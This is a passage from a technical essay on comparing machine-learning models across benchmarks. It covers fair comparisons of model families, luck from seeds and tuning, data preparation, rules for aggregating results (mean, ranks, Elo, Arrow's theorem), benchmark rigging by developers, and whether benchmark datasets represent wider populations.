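The multinomial logit averages 54.50% accuracy, the nested logit 55.01% and the mixed logit 52.58%. The mixed logit's average is about two points lower almost entirely because it excludes the larger samples. Training on 10,000 examples could take more than ten hours, so the mixed logit ran only on the samples of 1,000. On those samples, the multinomial logit averages 52.70% and the nested logit 52.56%, nearly the same as the mixed logit.

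The logit family's average pools all 33 accuracies of the three logits, including five from the mixed logit. Without those five, the average rises from 54.43% to 54.75%, and the neural networks' lead shrinks from 3.36 percentage points to 3.03.

The benchmark nominally has 2,835 combinations of model, survey, sample size and outcome, of which the team ran 1,394. Of the 1,441 missing combinations, 1,365 were unavailable for every model because the surveys lacked the data, so only the other 76 can favour one family over another.

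Those 76 still matter for the families they affect. Gaussian processes compare every pair of cases, so ten times as many examples need a hundred times as much memory. The team's computer could not handle the larger samples. Accuracy over all models rises from 51.6% with 1,000 examples to 55.3% with 10,000 and 57.4% with 100,000, so a typical model run only on the smallest samples would average about three points less than one run on all three sizes.

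### The advantage of entering more members

A family with more members has more chances to produce a high score. Suppose all members of two families are equally good, and their measured accuracies differ only by chance, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ around a common mean μ. The expected score of the best of n members is

E(best of n) = μ + aₙσ

where aₙ is 0.85 for three members and 1.74 for fifteen. If σ is 1.5 points, the best of 15 should score about 2.6 points above the mean and the best of three about 1.3 points above it. The larger family gets an advantage of 1.3 points for nothing. Since each of the 18 models is equally likely to come first, the larger family also has the top model 15 times out of 18, or 83% of the time.

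Real members differ in quality as well as luck. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ and chance adds an independent error of ε, the share of the best member's apparent advantage that should survive on new data is

τ² / (τ² + ε²)

With τ = 1.2 and ε = 0.9, the measured accuracies still have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but the share is 0.64. About 0.85 of the 1.3 points would then be a real benefit of having more versions to choose from. A researcher can remove the rest by using some datasets to pick the best member and others to measure its accuracy.

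In the travel study, the best network leads the best discrete choice model by up to 4.7 points. Some of that lead could come from testing 15 networks against only three discrete choice models, but probably not most of it, especially as averaging over 14 contexts removes much of the luck. Adding models to a family lowers its average, however, if the extra ones are weak.

### Luck from seeds, splits and tuning

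The size of the chance differences depends on what researchers leave to chance. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this on five deep learning tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in images, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied one source of chance at a time, such as the network's random starting weights or the order of the examples, and trained each network 200 times per source.

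The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variation. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. To measure luck in tuning, the team repeated the whole search for good settings 20 times with each of three search methods. On average, this luck caused about as much variance as the starting weights did. The total variation was similar in size to the improvements researchers were publishing on the same tasks.

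Most of the variation from choosing examples matched a simple formula. If a model has a true accuracy p and the test set has n cases, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 test cases, the standard error is 1.45 points, close to the 1.5 in the calculation above. Part of this error cancels when models are compared on the same test cases.

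Many researchers tune a model once and then train it several times with new starting weights. The average of k such runs has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρV

where V is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs that share the same settings. However many runs they add, the variance never falls below ρV. If ρ is 0.5, even a hundred runs are no better than two that each include fresh tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying only the starting weights did about this well on the task where it worked best. Varying the data split and every other source except tuning worked much better at no extra cost. A hundred runs of this kind took 21 hours, against 1,070 hours with fresh tuning each time.

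The team also simulated how often researchers would draw the wrong conclusion. Comparing one run of each model produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the meaningful differences. The team's own rule, which requires one model to beat the other in about 75% of paired runs, produced a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the meaningful differences. These rates come from five deep learning tasks, so they may not carry over to forests or logits. Bouthillier and colleagues add that with hundreds of entrants, the choice of a winner is partly arbitrary, because another test set could have changed the order.

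### Neural networks and boosted trees on 176 datasets

In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) asked whether the choice between neural networks and boosted trees mattered as much as the debate about it suggested. They compared 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets with between 32 and about a million examples. Three of the algorithms were boosted trees, eleven were neural networks and five were simpler methods such as logistic regression. Each algorithm had up to ten hours per data split to try its default settings and 29 random alternatives. They trained 538,650 models in total.

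On the 98 datasets that every algorithm completed, CatBoost had the best mean rank for accuracy, 5.50. An early version of TabPFN was second with 5.89, although it was given at most 3,000 training examples per dataset. XGBoost had 6.87, and ResNet, the best of the other neural networks, had 7.65. Almost every algorithm came first on at least one dataset and last on another.

The team left TabPFN out when it compared families, because it works so differently from the other networks. Without it, the best boosted-tree model ranks about two places above the best network, and the average boosted-tree model ranks about three places above the average network (6.9 against 10.3). If TabPFN is counted as a network, the best members of the two families rank almost equally, and TabPFN came first by log loss.

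To see how often the choice of family made little difference, McElfresh and colleagues rescaled accuracy on each dataset so that the worst algorithm scored 0 and the best scored 1. They called a family high-performing if any member reached 0.99. If the worst algorithm has an accuracy of 70% and the best 90%, that member must come within 0.2 percentage points of the best. By this standard, the datasets were fairly evenly divided among boosted trees, networks and simpler methods, with boosted trees slightly ahead and many datasets suiting more than one family. With a threshold of 0.9999, boosted trees were the only high-performing family on most datasets. Boosted trees therefore usually came first, but often by a margin that few users would notice.

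For each dataset, the team then compared the gap between the best boosted tree model and the best network, both at default settings, to the improvement from lightly tuning CatBoost. Tuning made more difference on about a third of the datasets, which is a good reason not to skip it after choosing a family. On the other two thirds, the choice of family mattered at least as much.

Tuning also helped some algorithms far more than others. This table gives mean ranks on 104 datasets, with the default and tuned versions ranked together as separate entrants. Lower is better.

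| Algorithm | Family | Default | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 14.4 | 13.2 |
| ResNet | Neural network | 13.9 | 11.5 |
| SAINT | Neural network | 14.5 | 12.3 |
| FT-Transformer | Neural network | 18.0 | 12.8 |

CatBoost's default version ranks ahead of every tuned network in this comparison, which did not include TabPFN. But LightGBM is well ahead of FT-Transformer when both use default settings and slightly behind it when both are tuned. A benchmark that tests only default versions can therefore rank models in the wrong order for people who tune them.

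Boosted trees did relatively better on datasets that were large, had many examples per input, or were irregular, meaning that their inputs had skewed distributions or many extreme values. XGBoost came first on each of the seven largest datasets. These tendencies were fairly weak. Dataset size was the trait most closely linked to LightGBM's relative performance, but its correlation with LightGBM's log loss was only about −0.32, so size accounted for about a tenth of the variation.

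The slowest networks often failed on large datasets, and SAINT completed only 138 of the 176. The main ranking uses only the datasets that every algorithm finished, which makes the comparison even but leaves out many of the large datasets that suit boosted trees. In a rougher ranking that uses all available results, LightGBM rises from eighth to fourth among the algorithms that appear in both rankings.

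### Later results on the same questions

Foundation models like the one McElfresh and colleagues set aside now lead TabArena. So if accuracy is the main concern, the 2023 advice to try simple methods first and then tune CatBoost lightly is out of date for most small and medium-sized tables.

Among older models, the ranking still depends on tuning. Tuning and ensembling together add 257 Elo points to the neural network RealMLP but only 39 to CatBoost, which moves RealMLP from below CatBoost to above it.

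The link between dataset traits and the winning family has held up less well. Herre and colleagues found no trait that reliably predicted whether neural networks or trees would do better. XGBoost did best on MultiTab's large datasets, but networks trained from scratch do best on BeyondArena's largest, so large size alone is no longer a safe reason to choose trees.

### Preparing the data for each model

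Most benchmarks prepare every dataset in the same basic way, for example by filling in missing values with averages. People who work on a single dataset often do much more, such as combining inputs, counting how often each category occurs, or building new columns from what they know about the problem. In *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024) tested whether this extra preparation changes the order of the models.

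They used ten datasets from Kaggle, a website where companies run prediction competitions, and rebuilt the data preparation from one expert solution for each. They tested three boosted tree models and four neural networks with standard preparation, expert preparation, and a version of the expert preparation that also used the test cases' inputs but not their outcomes. They ran each model with default settings, after 20 rounds of tuning, and after 100 rounds. Each model's score was the position its predictions would have reached on the competition's final leaderboard.

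With standard data preparation, CatBoost was clearly the best model. With expert preparation, the order changed considerably, the gaps shrank, and XGBoost did about as well as CatBoost on average. Preparation also improved the results more than tuning did. Tschalzev and colleagues explain that CatBoost automatically builds some of the same inputs from categories, so it gained less from expert preparation.

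Two insurance datasets show how much the choice of encoding for categories can matter. One-hot encoding gives every category its own yes-or-no column, while target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome of its training examples. The figures are the share of competition entries that each model would have matched or beaten.

| Model | Safe drivers: built-in method | Safe drivers: one-hot | Claims: built-in method | Claims: target encoding |
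|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69% | 99% | 40% | 99% |
| LightGBM | 54% | 94% | 35% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 71% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

On the claims data, CatBoost's leaderboard position is 60 percentage points above XGBoost's, but this lead almost disappears after one change to how the categories are coded. Where many entries have nearly the same score, a tiny gain in accuracy can move a model past hundreds of them. The team lacked the resources to repeat its runs, so small differences on single datasets may be luck. The study came before the current foundation models, so it doesn't show how much those would gain from expert preparation.

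Either kind of preparation can be fair, depending on who will use the model. Someone who wants a tool that works without much effort should give CatBoost credit for what it does automatically. A team with an expert should compare the models after the expert has prepared the data, and will probably find that the choice of model matters less.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison of families needs the following to be the same on both sides:

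- **Datasets and splits.** Every member needs a result on every dataset, or the researcher needs a rule, fixed in advance, for scoring failures. Dropping the datasets that caused failures can favour slow models.
- **Chances to win.** If the claim is about best members, each family should enter the same number, or the researcher should choose each family's entrant without using the final test data.
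- **Tuning.** Both families need the same budget, and the search must not use the test cases.
- **Preparation.** Both families should get the same basic preparation or the same amount of expert help.
- **Sources of luck.** The researcher should vary splits, seeds and, if affordable, the tuning itself for both families.

The researcher should also assign each model to a family before seeing the results, because moving one model, such as TabPFN or SimpleLogistic, can change which family has the best member.

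An equal tuning budget can mean an equal number of trials or an equal amount of time. In the study by McElfresh and colleagues, LightGBM took an average of 0.87 seconds to train per 1,000 examples and SAINT took 170 seconds, so LightGBM could complete almost 200 trials in the time SAINT needs for one. Limiting each model to one hour instead of 30 trials therefore favors LightGBM. A comparison with equal time is more useful to someone who has to deliver a model by the end of the day, while someone with plenty of computing power can learn more from one in which every model had enough trials to stop improving.

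## How results from many datasets are combined

After a fair comparison, a researcher still needs a rule for turning the table of accuracies into a ranking of models. One rule is to take each model's mean accuracy. TabArena uses Elo ratings, and Demšar recommends ranking the models on each dataset. These rules can put different models first from the same table.

### Five rules and one table

Suppose k models each have an accuracy on all M datasets, and Yᵢⱼ is the accuracy of model i on dataset j. Five common rules are:

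- **Mean:** (1/M) Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ
- **Normalised score:** (1/M) Σⱼ (Yᵢⱼ − worstⱼ) / (bestⱼ − worstⱼ), where bestⱼ and worstⱼ are the highest and lowest accuracies on dataset j
- **Mean rank:** (1/M) Σⱼ rankᵢⱼ, where the best model on a dataset has rank 1
- **Win rate:** Wᵢ / (M(k − 1)), where Wᵢ is the number of contests that model i wins when it meets every other model once on each dataset
- **Elo or Bradley–Terry rating:** the ratings that maximise Σ W_ab ln P(a beats b), where W_ab is the number of datasets on which a beats b and P is the Elo formula given earlier

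*GenArena* (2026), a comparison of image generators, fits its Elo ratings this way. The Bradley–Terry model is the Elo model on a different scale. It gives each model a strength β and sets P(a beats b) = β_a / (β_a + β_b). *TaskBridge* (2026), which compares methods for finding anomalies in tables, converts strengths to ratings with R = 1000 + 400 log₁₀ β and counts a tie as half a win for each side.

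An invented table of three models on five datasets shows how much the rule can matter. The accuracies are in per cent.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 81 | 65 | 80 | 66 |
| Model B | 72 | 78 | 66 | 81 | 76 |
| Model C | 70 | 77 | 70 | 85 | 75 |

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76.4 | 74.6 | 75.4 | A |
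| Normalised score | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.58 | C |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | B |
| Win rate | 40% | 60% | 50% | B |
| Elo (average set to 1000) | 953 | 1047 | 1000 | B |

Every model wins under some rule, and B is first by mean rank but last by mean accuracy.

Mean rank, win rate and Elo agree here because of how they are calculated. With k models and no ties, the win rate equals (k − mean rank) / (k − 1), so the two always give the same order. When every model is tested on every dataset, each pair of models is compared equally often, so the model with more wins also gets the higher Elo rating. A paper that reports all three is therefore repeating the same evidence. *TaskBridge* averages each method's place on eight summaries, which include both mean ranks and Elo ratings, so an order based on wins gets extra weight.

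### What each rule keeps and discards

A has the highest mean accuracy only because of dataset 1, where it is 18 points ahead of B. On the other four datasets, A averages 73.0%, B 75.3% and C 76.8%, so A would rank last without dataset 1. By the argument from expected accuracy, someone who faces datasets like these five should still choose A, because the mean takes the size of each gap into account.

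Ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps. B's one-point win over C on dataset 5 counts as much as A's 18-point win over B on dataset 1. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting models' probabilities, reports win rates first and average improvements as a supplement, because each measure has a weakness. Win rates count a marginal win the same as a large one, while average improvements give more weight to experiments where the original error was large.

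The normalised score keeps some information about the size of the gaps between models but rescales every dataset to the same range. C gets 0.9 on dataset 5 because it is one point behind the best model and nine ahead of the worst. If A had scored 74% there instead of 66%, C's score would have fallen to 0.5, even if the accuracies of B and C had stayed the same. TabArena's version gives 0 to the median model and to everything below it, so a model far below the median scores the same as one just below it.

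TabArena's second main measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the model's own:

improvability = average over j of (eᵢⱼ − lowest error on j) / eᵢⱼ

where eᵢⱼ is the error of model i on dataset j. In the example it is 14% for A, 18% for C and 22% for B, and lower is better. Elo and improvability therefore give opposite orders, a sharper version of their disagreement over TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM.

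A single rating also doesn't show which kinds of dataset a model wins on. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) points out that one Elo score puts all models on a single scale, whereas win rates for separate categories do not. Suppose one model wins on every small dataset and its rival wins on every large one, and there are equally many of each. Their ratings are equal, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning on any dataset, even though the dataset's size determines the winner.

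### How other entrants change the order

Adding a model D that is one point less accurate than C on every dataset would change which model in the example has the best mean rank. D would rank between C and B on datasets 3 and 4, moving B from second to third on both. B's mean rank would worsen from 1.8 to 2.2 while C's stayed at 2.0, so C would overtake B. B would still be more accurate than C on three of the five datasets, and the mean accuracies of A, B and C would not change.

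Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, measured how much this matters for significance tests such as Nemenyi's by comparing seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They tested one pair, naive Bayes and a refinement called hidden naive Bayes, within groups of four classifiers. In the table, z is the gap in mean rank divided by the square root in Nemenyi's formula.

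| Other two models in the group | Gap in mean rank | z | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48 tree and AODE | 0.759 | 3.06 | 2.64 | Significant |
| J48 tree and grafted J48 tree | 0.611 | 2.46 | 2.64 | Not significant |

The accuracies of the two models are identical in both rows. There are ten ways to choose the other two models from the remaining five, and the difference was significant in seven of the ten. A signed-rank test on the pair alone gives p = 0.0002 whichever other models are in the study.

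The opposite error can also occur. In an invented example from the same paper, two algorithms each win on ten of 20 datasets, always by 30 points, so neither is better on average. When three more algorithms are added to the comparison, the test finds a significant difference between the original two. Benavoli and colleagues warn that this can happen in practice when researchers include weaker variants of a new method alongside it. When the new method beats an old rival, the variants tend to rank between them and widen the gap, but when the rival wins, they do not widen its lead. Benavoli and colleagues therefore prefer to test each pair separately.

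Elo has the same problem. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), a study of AI systems that judge images, examined 13,500 possible sets of results for three contenders and a fourth that loses to all of them. In some of these, adding the fourth changed which contender came first under Elo, Bradley–Terry or the Borda count, a voting rule equivalent to mean rank.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based only on rankings can avoid every such difficulty. If each dataset is a voter that ranks at least three models, no rule can do all of the following:

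- produce a consistent order for every possible combination of rankings
- put A above B whenever every dataset does
- decide between A and B without regard to other models
- avoid always following one particular dataset

Comparing two models by majority vote across datasets ignores the other models, but the results can form a cycle. If three datasets rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the mean, because the mean uses accuracies and not just ranks. However, the mean assumes that a point of accuracy means the same on every dataset, which Webb doubted.

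*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for these problems in the results of HELM, a benchmark of language models, on 57 exam subjects. The voters were measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length. The team found circular majorities in 51 subjects, and in 44, adding one model reversed the order of two others. They searched for such cases, so the counts show that they are easy to find, but not that they are typical. Speed and accuracy also conflict more than accuracies on two datasets usually do.

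The same paper proves that majorities are consistent under certain conditions. One is that the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures. Researchers can check their own results for circles before deciding that a ranking is impossible.

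### What TabArena's measures reward

In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev and colleagues added invented models to the 27 real ones in TabArena and recalculated the leaderboard. One invented model came sixth on every dataset. It ranked first by both Elo and mean rank, because no real model ranked high consistently enough to average sixth or better.

Another invented model came first on some datasets and last on all the others. Even with first place on more than half of the datasets, it missed the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five measures: Elo, mean rank, normalised score and improvability. With 28 entrants, a model that is first on 60% of datasets and last on the rest has a mean rank of

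0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 28 = 11.8

which is far worse than the steady 6. The exception was the harmonic mean rank, M / Σⱼ (1/rankᵢⱼ). On this measure the erratic model has about 1.6 and the steady one 6, because a drop from first place to second costs much more than a drop from 20th to last.

Tschalzev and colleagues propose counting what a model does on individual datasets instead. On each dataset they take the model with the lowest average error and compare it with every other model, using a one-sided signed-rank test over the splits at the 5% level. The best model and all the models that it does not significantly beat form the peak group. A model is then

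- **irreplaceable** on the dataset if it is the only member of the peak group
- **sufficient** if it belongs to the peak group, alone or with others
- **fallible** if the median model is significantly better than it
- **redundant** if it is neither sufficient nor fallible.

Nine of the 27 models are irreplaceable on at least one dataset. RealMLP ranks only 13th for sufficiency, but it has the second-best record for avoiding fallible results, which explains its high rank when TabArena began. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 look similar on the leaderboard, yet each is irreplaceable on several datasets, so a user who drops either one will get worse results on those datasets.

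The team also added the models in roughly the order of their release. TabPFNv2 would have been irreplaceable on 17 of the 51 datasets when it appeared, more than any other model at its release. On nine datasets, no newer model has improved on the older baselines.

Tschalzev and colleagues treat two models as performing equally well when a test finds no significant difference between them. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, because the test may have too little power to detect a difference. On the larger datasets, which have only nine splits, a model could therefore count as sufficient even if it is worse by an amount that matters to a user. A region of practical equivalence would be a stricter standard. The counts also depend on which models are compared. If two near-identical copies of an outstanding model were included, neither would count as irreplaceable.

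### Predicting the next winner

Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, starts from a puzzle with the same records as models A and B above: one algorithm wins once and comes second four times, while another wins twice and comes third three times. Painsky's answer is to estimate each algorithm's chance of coming first on a new dataset. The obvious estimate is its share of past wins. Painsky also gives some weight to lower places:

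estimated chance = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃) / M

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the numbers of first, second and third places, and the weights add up to 1. The method leaves out one dataset at a time and picks the weights that best predict the winner on the missing one.

One test used 36 hard datasets from the study by McElfresh and colleagues. CatBoost and XGBoost won equally often, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost only five. The new method gives XGBoost a 28% chance of winning the next dataset and CatBoost 24%. On held-out datasets, the new method's prediction error was 1.78, compared with 1.86 for counting wins, 1.91 for the Borda count and 1.97 for Bradley–Terry. In a benchmark of 111 datasets, its advantage over counting wins was smaller, with an error of 2.42 compared with 2.45.

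Part of this advantage comes from the choice of target, because Borda and Bradley–Terry scores summarise a model's whole record and do not estimate its chance of coming first among many. Some of the rankings were also incomplete, because Painsky had only the top three places for the 36 hard datasets. Still, the test suits a user who wants the model most likely to win, and it suggests that near misses are informative.

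### How many datasets it takes to change the winner

Developers can raise a model's place by training it on a benchmark's own test data. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many datasets this would take under different rules. Under the mean, a developer should start with the datasets that offer the largest gains and stop when

sum of gains ≥ M × (leader's mean − own mean)

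A model whose average accuracy is 4 points behind over 50 datasets needs 200 more points in total to catch up, which it can gain by going from 60% to 100% on five datasets. Under the win rate, a perfect score on a dataset counts no more than a narrow first place, so the developer has to interfere with many more datasets.

The table gives the median number of datasets needed, taking each model in turn as the one to promote. Both benchmarks test language models.

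| Rule | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Majority in every pairing | 29 | 12 |
| Win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The calculation favors the cheater because it assumes that training on a dataset gives a perfect score there and changes nothing elsewhere. The medians also include many weak models that no developer could plausibly pass off as the best. The rules differ less among models that need to train on at most five tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, these are 0.98% of models under the mean, 0.49% under the win rate and 0.33% under majority voting, so the win rate is not the safest rule against cheating by a strong contender.

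Accidental leakage that inflates a model's accuracy on a few datasets can put that model first by mean accuracy, but it usually changes the model's rank by win rate less. HELM's maintainers have used both methods. They first chose the win rate because their tasks used different measures. In 2025 they chose the mean score for a new version, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison.

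### What counts as one result

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) compare 12 forecasting models on 98 tasks in the TIME benchmark. For each task, they divide the model's error by that of a simple method that repeats the last season. They then combine the ratios across tasks with a geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of N ratios. If a model has twice the simple method's error on one task and half of it on another, its geometric mean is 1, whereas the ordinary mean would be 1.25.

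With one ratio per task, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex were the top three. A task can contain many separate series, and the team also calculated a ratio for each series and averaged these ratios across series that shared a pattern, such as a strong trend. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 mostly stayed in the top two, while TiRex moved between third and fifth. Qiao and colleagues call the right level of averaging an open question. The same question applies to the American travel survey, which can count as three datasets or as one.

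Islam and Mohammed (2026) report a much larger change in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*. Their employer, an online marketplace for technical repairs, forecasts its sales by taking the figure for the same month of the previous year and adjusting it for recent momentum. For total sales, this method ranked second of 19, and no rival was significantly better. For 1,887 individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 rivals were significantly better. When both comparisons used the same 19 methods and the same dates, it still fell from second to 17th.

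The ups and downs of individual customers cancel out in the total. In a typical month, the total moves by 7% of its average level, compared with 32% for the median customer. Almost any method can forecast a series that smooth. The same pattern appeared in public sales data from Walmart, where a similar method ranked first of seven for the total and last for individual products. In Australian tourism data, that method also ranked first for the total and last for the individual series, but those series are already fairly smooth, and only one of the six other methods was significantly better on them.

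Forecasting a total is a different task from forecasting its parts, so averaging only partly explains this reversal. An account manager should replace the old method, but a finance department that needs the total can keep it. Scoring the forecast ranges instead of the single best guesses also reordered the methods, with a rank correlation of only 0.39 between the two orders.

For each customer, the marketplace's system combines the three methods that did best on that customer's past data. This closed 55% of the gap between always using the old method and picking the best method with hindsight. Using the strongest single method for all customers closed 52 to 54%, so choosing methods separately for each customer added very little.

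### Leaving some models unranked

A researcher can also decline to rank models when the order depends on the rule. In the simplest version, one model dominates another if, for every accuracy level, it reaches that level on at least as many datasets. To check this, the researcher sorts each model's accuracies from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. In the example, the sorted accuracies are 65, 66, 80, 81, 90 for A, 66, 72, 76, 78, 81 for B and 70, 70, 75, 77, 85 for C. Each of these models is ahead of each of the other two in at least one position, so all three stay unranked. Only D has a definite place, which is below C.

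Jansen and colleagues extend this idea to several measures at once. One model dominates another if its expected value is at least as high under every way of valuing the results that is consistent with their order and, where the scale allows it, with the sizes of the differences between them. Using the sizes lets the method rank more pairs of models than the simple version can.

They applied it to eight models on 16 datasets, measuring accuracy, the area under the ROC curve and the Brier score. Gradient boosting dominated all the other models. Random forests and boosting with very small trees came next, but neither dominated the other under any setting. The team's more sensitive test found boosting significantly better than five of the other seven models, but not significantly better than random forests or a standard regression model. A strict correction for all 56 comparisons would require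 p-values below about 0.0009, and most of these results would not meet that threshold.

A partial order is useful for making a shortlist of models. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, a 2024 paper, defines the shortlist as the models that no other model dominates, and gives a test for whether a new model belongs on it. An analyst who has to pick one model still needs a reason to choose among those on the shortlist.

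### Rules for different purposes

Mean accuracy is the natural rule for choosing a safe default model if a point of accuracy is worth the same on every dataset. If the datasets use different measures of error, as TabArena's do, mean rank or Elo can reasonably replace it. For an analyst who must avoid bad failures, how often a model fails badly also matters, because a good mean can hide such failures. A model that ranks sixth on every dataset would be a sensible choice for that analyst.

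A specialist is more useful to someone who has data and can run several models on it. A model that is first on 60% of datasets and last on the rest is a bad default, but cross-validation on a dataset of reasonable size will usually show when it fails. The number of first places, irreplaceability and the harmonic mean rank all favour such models. Tschalzev and colleagues suggest starting with a model that rarely fails, then trying one that is often sufficient, and finally the irreplaceable ones.

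To measure progress, researchers need to know what a new model adds to those that already exist. One way to calculate this is

gain = (1/M) Σⱼ max(0, new model's accuracy on j − best earlier accuracy on j)

In the example, adding A to B and C raises the best available accuracy by an average of 4.2 points. Adding C to A and B raises it by 1.6, and adding B to A and C raises it by only 0.2, although B has the highest Elo rating. These figures are upper limits, because users will not always pick the most accurate model for their dataset. They are also biased upwards when accuracies are noisy, because the gain on a dataset can't fall below zero, so lucky results aren't offset by unlucky ones. Identifying the datasets where the added model seems to lead, then measuring its gain again on fresh splits of them, removes most of this bias.

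## Whether a benchmark's datasets stand for any wider population

New splits of a dataset can show whether a lead holds on more cases of the same kind, but not whether it holds on other datasets. To judge that, analysts use standard errors, significance tests and confidence intervals over datasets, all of which treat the benchmark's datasets as independent draws from a wider population. If that assumption is wrong, the averages still describe the benchmark exactly, as Sikder and Pillutla point out in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026), but they may be a poor guide to other datasets.

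### How datasets get into a benchmark

People who build benchmarks rarely have a list of all relevant datasets to draw from, so they use what is public and manageable. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) took the 100 forecasting tasks in *fev-bench* from earlier benchmarks, competitions and public repositories. They consulted surveys of forecasting practice when choosing domains, but the mix is uneven, with 26 datasets about energy and five about nature. Some tasks are also closely related. Readings from the same two electricity transformers appear four times, at 15-minute, hourly, daily and weekly intervals.

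Benchmarks also share data. Twenty-one of the fev-bench tasks use data from GIFT-Eval, another forecasting benchmark, so a model that leads on both does so partly on the same data.

Macià and colleagues argued in 2013 that the choice of datasets can bias which learning method looks best. In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues used the term "benchmark lottery" for the way rankings depend on the choice of tasks. *Position*, a 2026 paper by YongKyung Oh, cites both papers and a 2025 study by Roque and colleagues, which showed that reporting results on only some datasets can make a large share of forecasting methods look like the best.

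Suppose a new model and an existing one are equally good on average, and their differences in accuracy over 20 datasets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. A researcher who reports only the five datasets that most favor the new model should expect a mean lead of about 4.9 points. A typical set of five such differences gives t ≈ 6 in a paired test, with p below 0.01. The test can't detect this selection, because it is valid only if the datasets were chosen without looking at the results.

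### Three checks on ten leaderboards

Oh examined how often a higher average comes with the other things that readers expect of a better model. For each pair of models, the study takes the one with the better mean and calculates three quantities from the paired differences:

- **Standardised size:** the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.
- **Win rate:** the share of datasets on which the model with the better mean also does better.
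- **Removal share:** the smallest share of datasets whose removal cancels or reverses the lead. To find it, the analyst removes the leader's most favourable datasets one by one.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if its standardised size is at most 0.2, its win rate is at most 60%, or its removal share is at most 20%. In the first section's invented example, the paired differences of +12, −2 and −1 give a standardised size of 3 / 7.8 ≈ 0.38 and a removal share of one dataset in three. Both are above Oh's thresholds, but the win rate is only 33%, so the comparison is fragile by Oh's criteria.

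The study covers the top 20 models on eight leaderboards and all 14 usable models on two others. The table gives the percentage of pairs that fail each check. The last column gives the percentage that differ significantly in a signed-rank test.

| Leaderboard | Datasets | Size | Win rate | Removal | Any check | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 | 75 |
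| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 | 49 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 | 9 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 | 64 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 | 36 |
| TabArena, two outcomes | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 | 44 |
| TabArena, more than two outcomes | 8 | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 | 7 |
| TabArena, numbers | 13 | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 | 38 |
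| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 | 58 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 | 65 |

Across the whole table, about 52% of the 1,702 pairs are fragile. The ten leaderboards come from seven benchmarks, since TabArena appears three times and TSFM-Bench twice. The 72 forecasting datasets are 18 distinct datasets, each counted at several forecast lengths. Squared errors give more weight to large misses, so a single unusual dataset can determine the average. The share of fragile pairs rises from 62% to 75% when squared errors replace absolute errors.

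The TabArena row for predicting numbers probably depends more on the datasets' units than on the models, because Oh averages raw errors, and an error in predicting a price can be thousands of times larger than an error in predicting a percentage. If one dataset out of 13 decided every comparison, the standardised size would always be 1/√13 ≈ 0.28. The average in the study is 0.28, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. TabArena's own leaderboard avoids this problem by using Elo ratings.

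On MMLU, fragility is highest among the best models, affecting 53% of pairs in the top ten, 39% in the top 20 and 20% in the top 60. Leading models tend to have similar average accuracy, and the first two differ by only 0.0007. A larger group includes more pairs of a strong and a weak model, which are easy to tell apart.

### Whether "fragile" sets the bar too low

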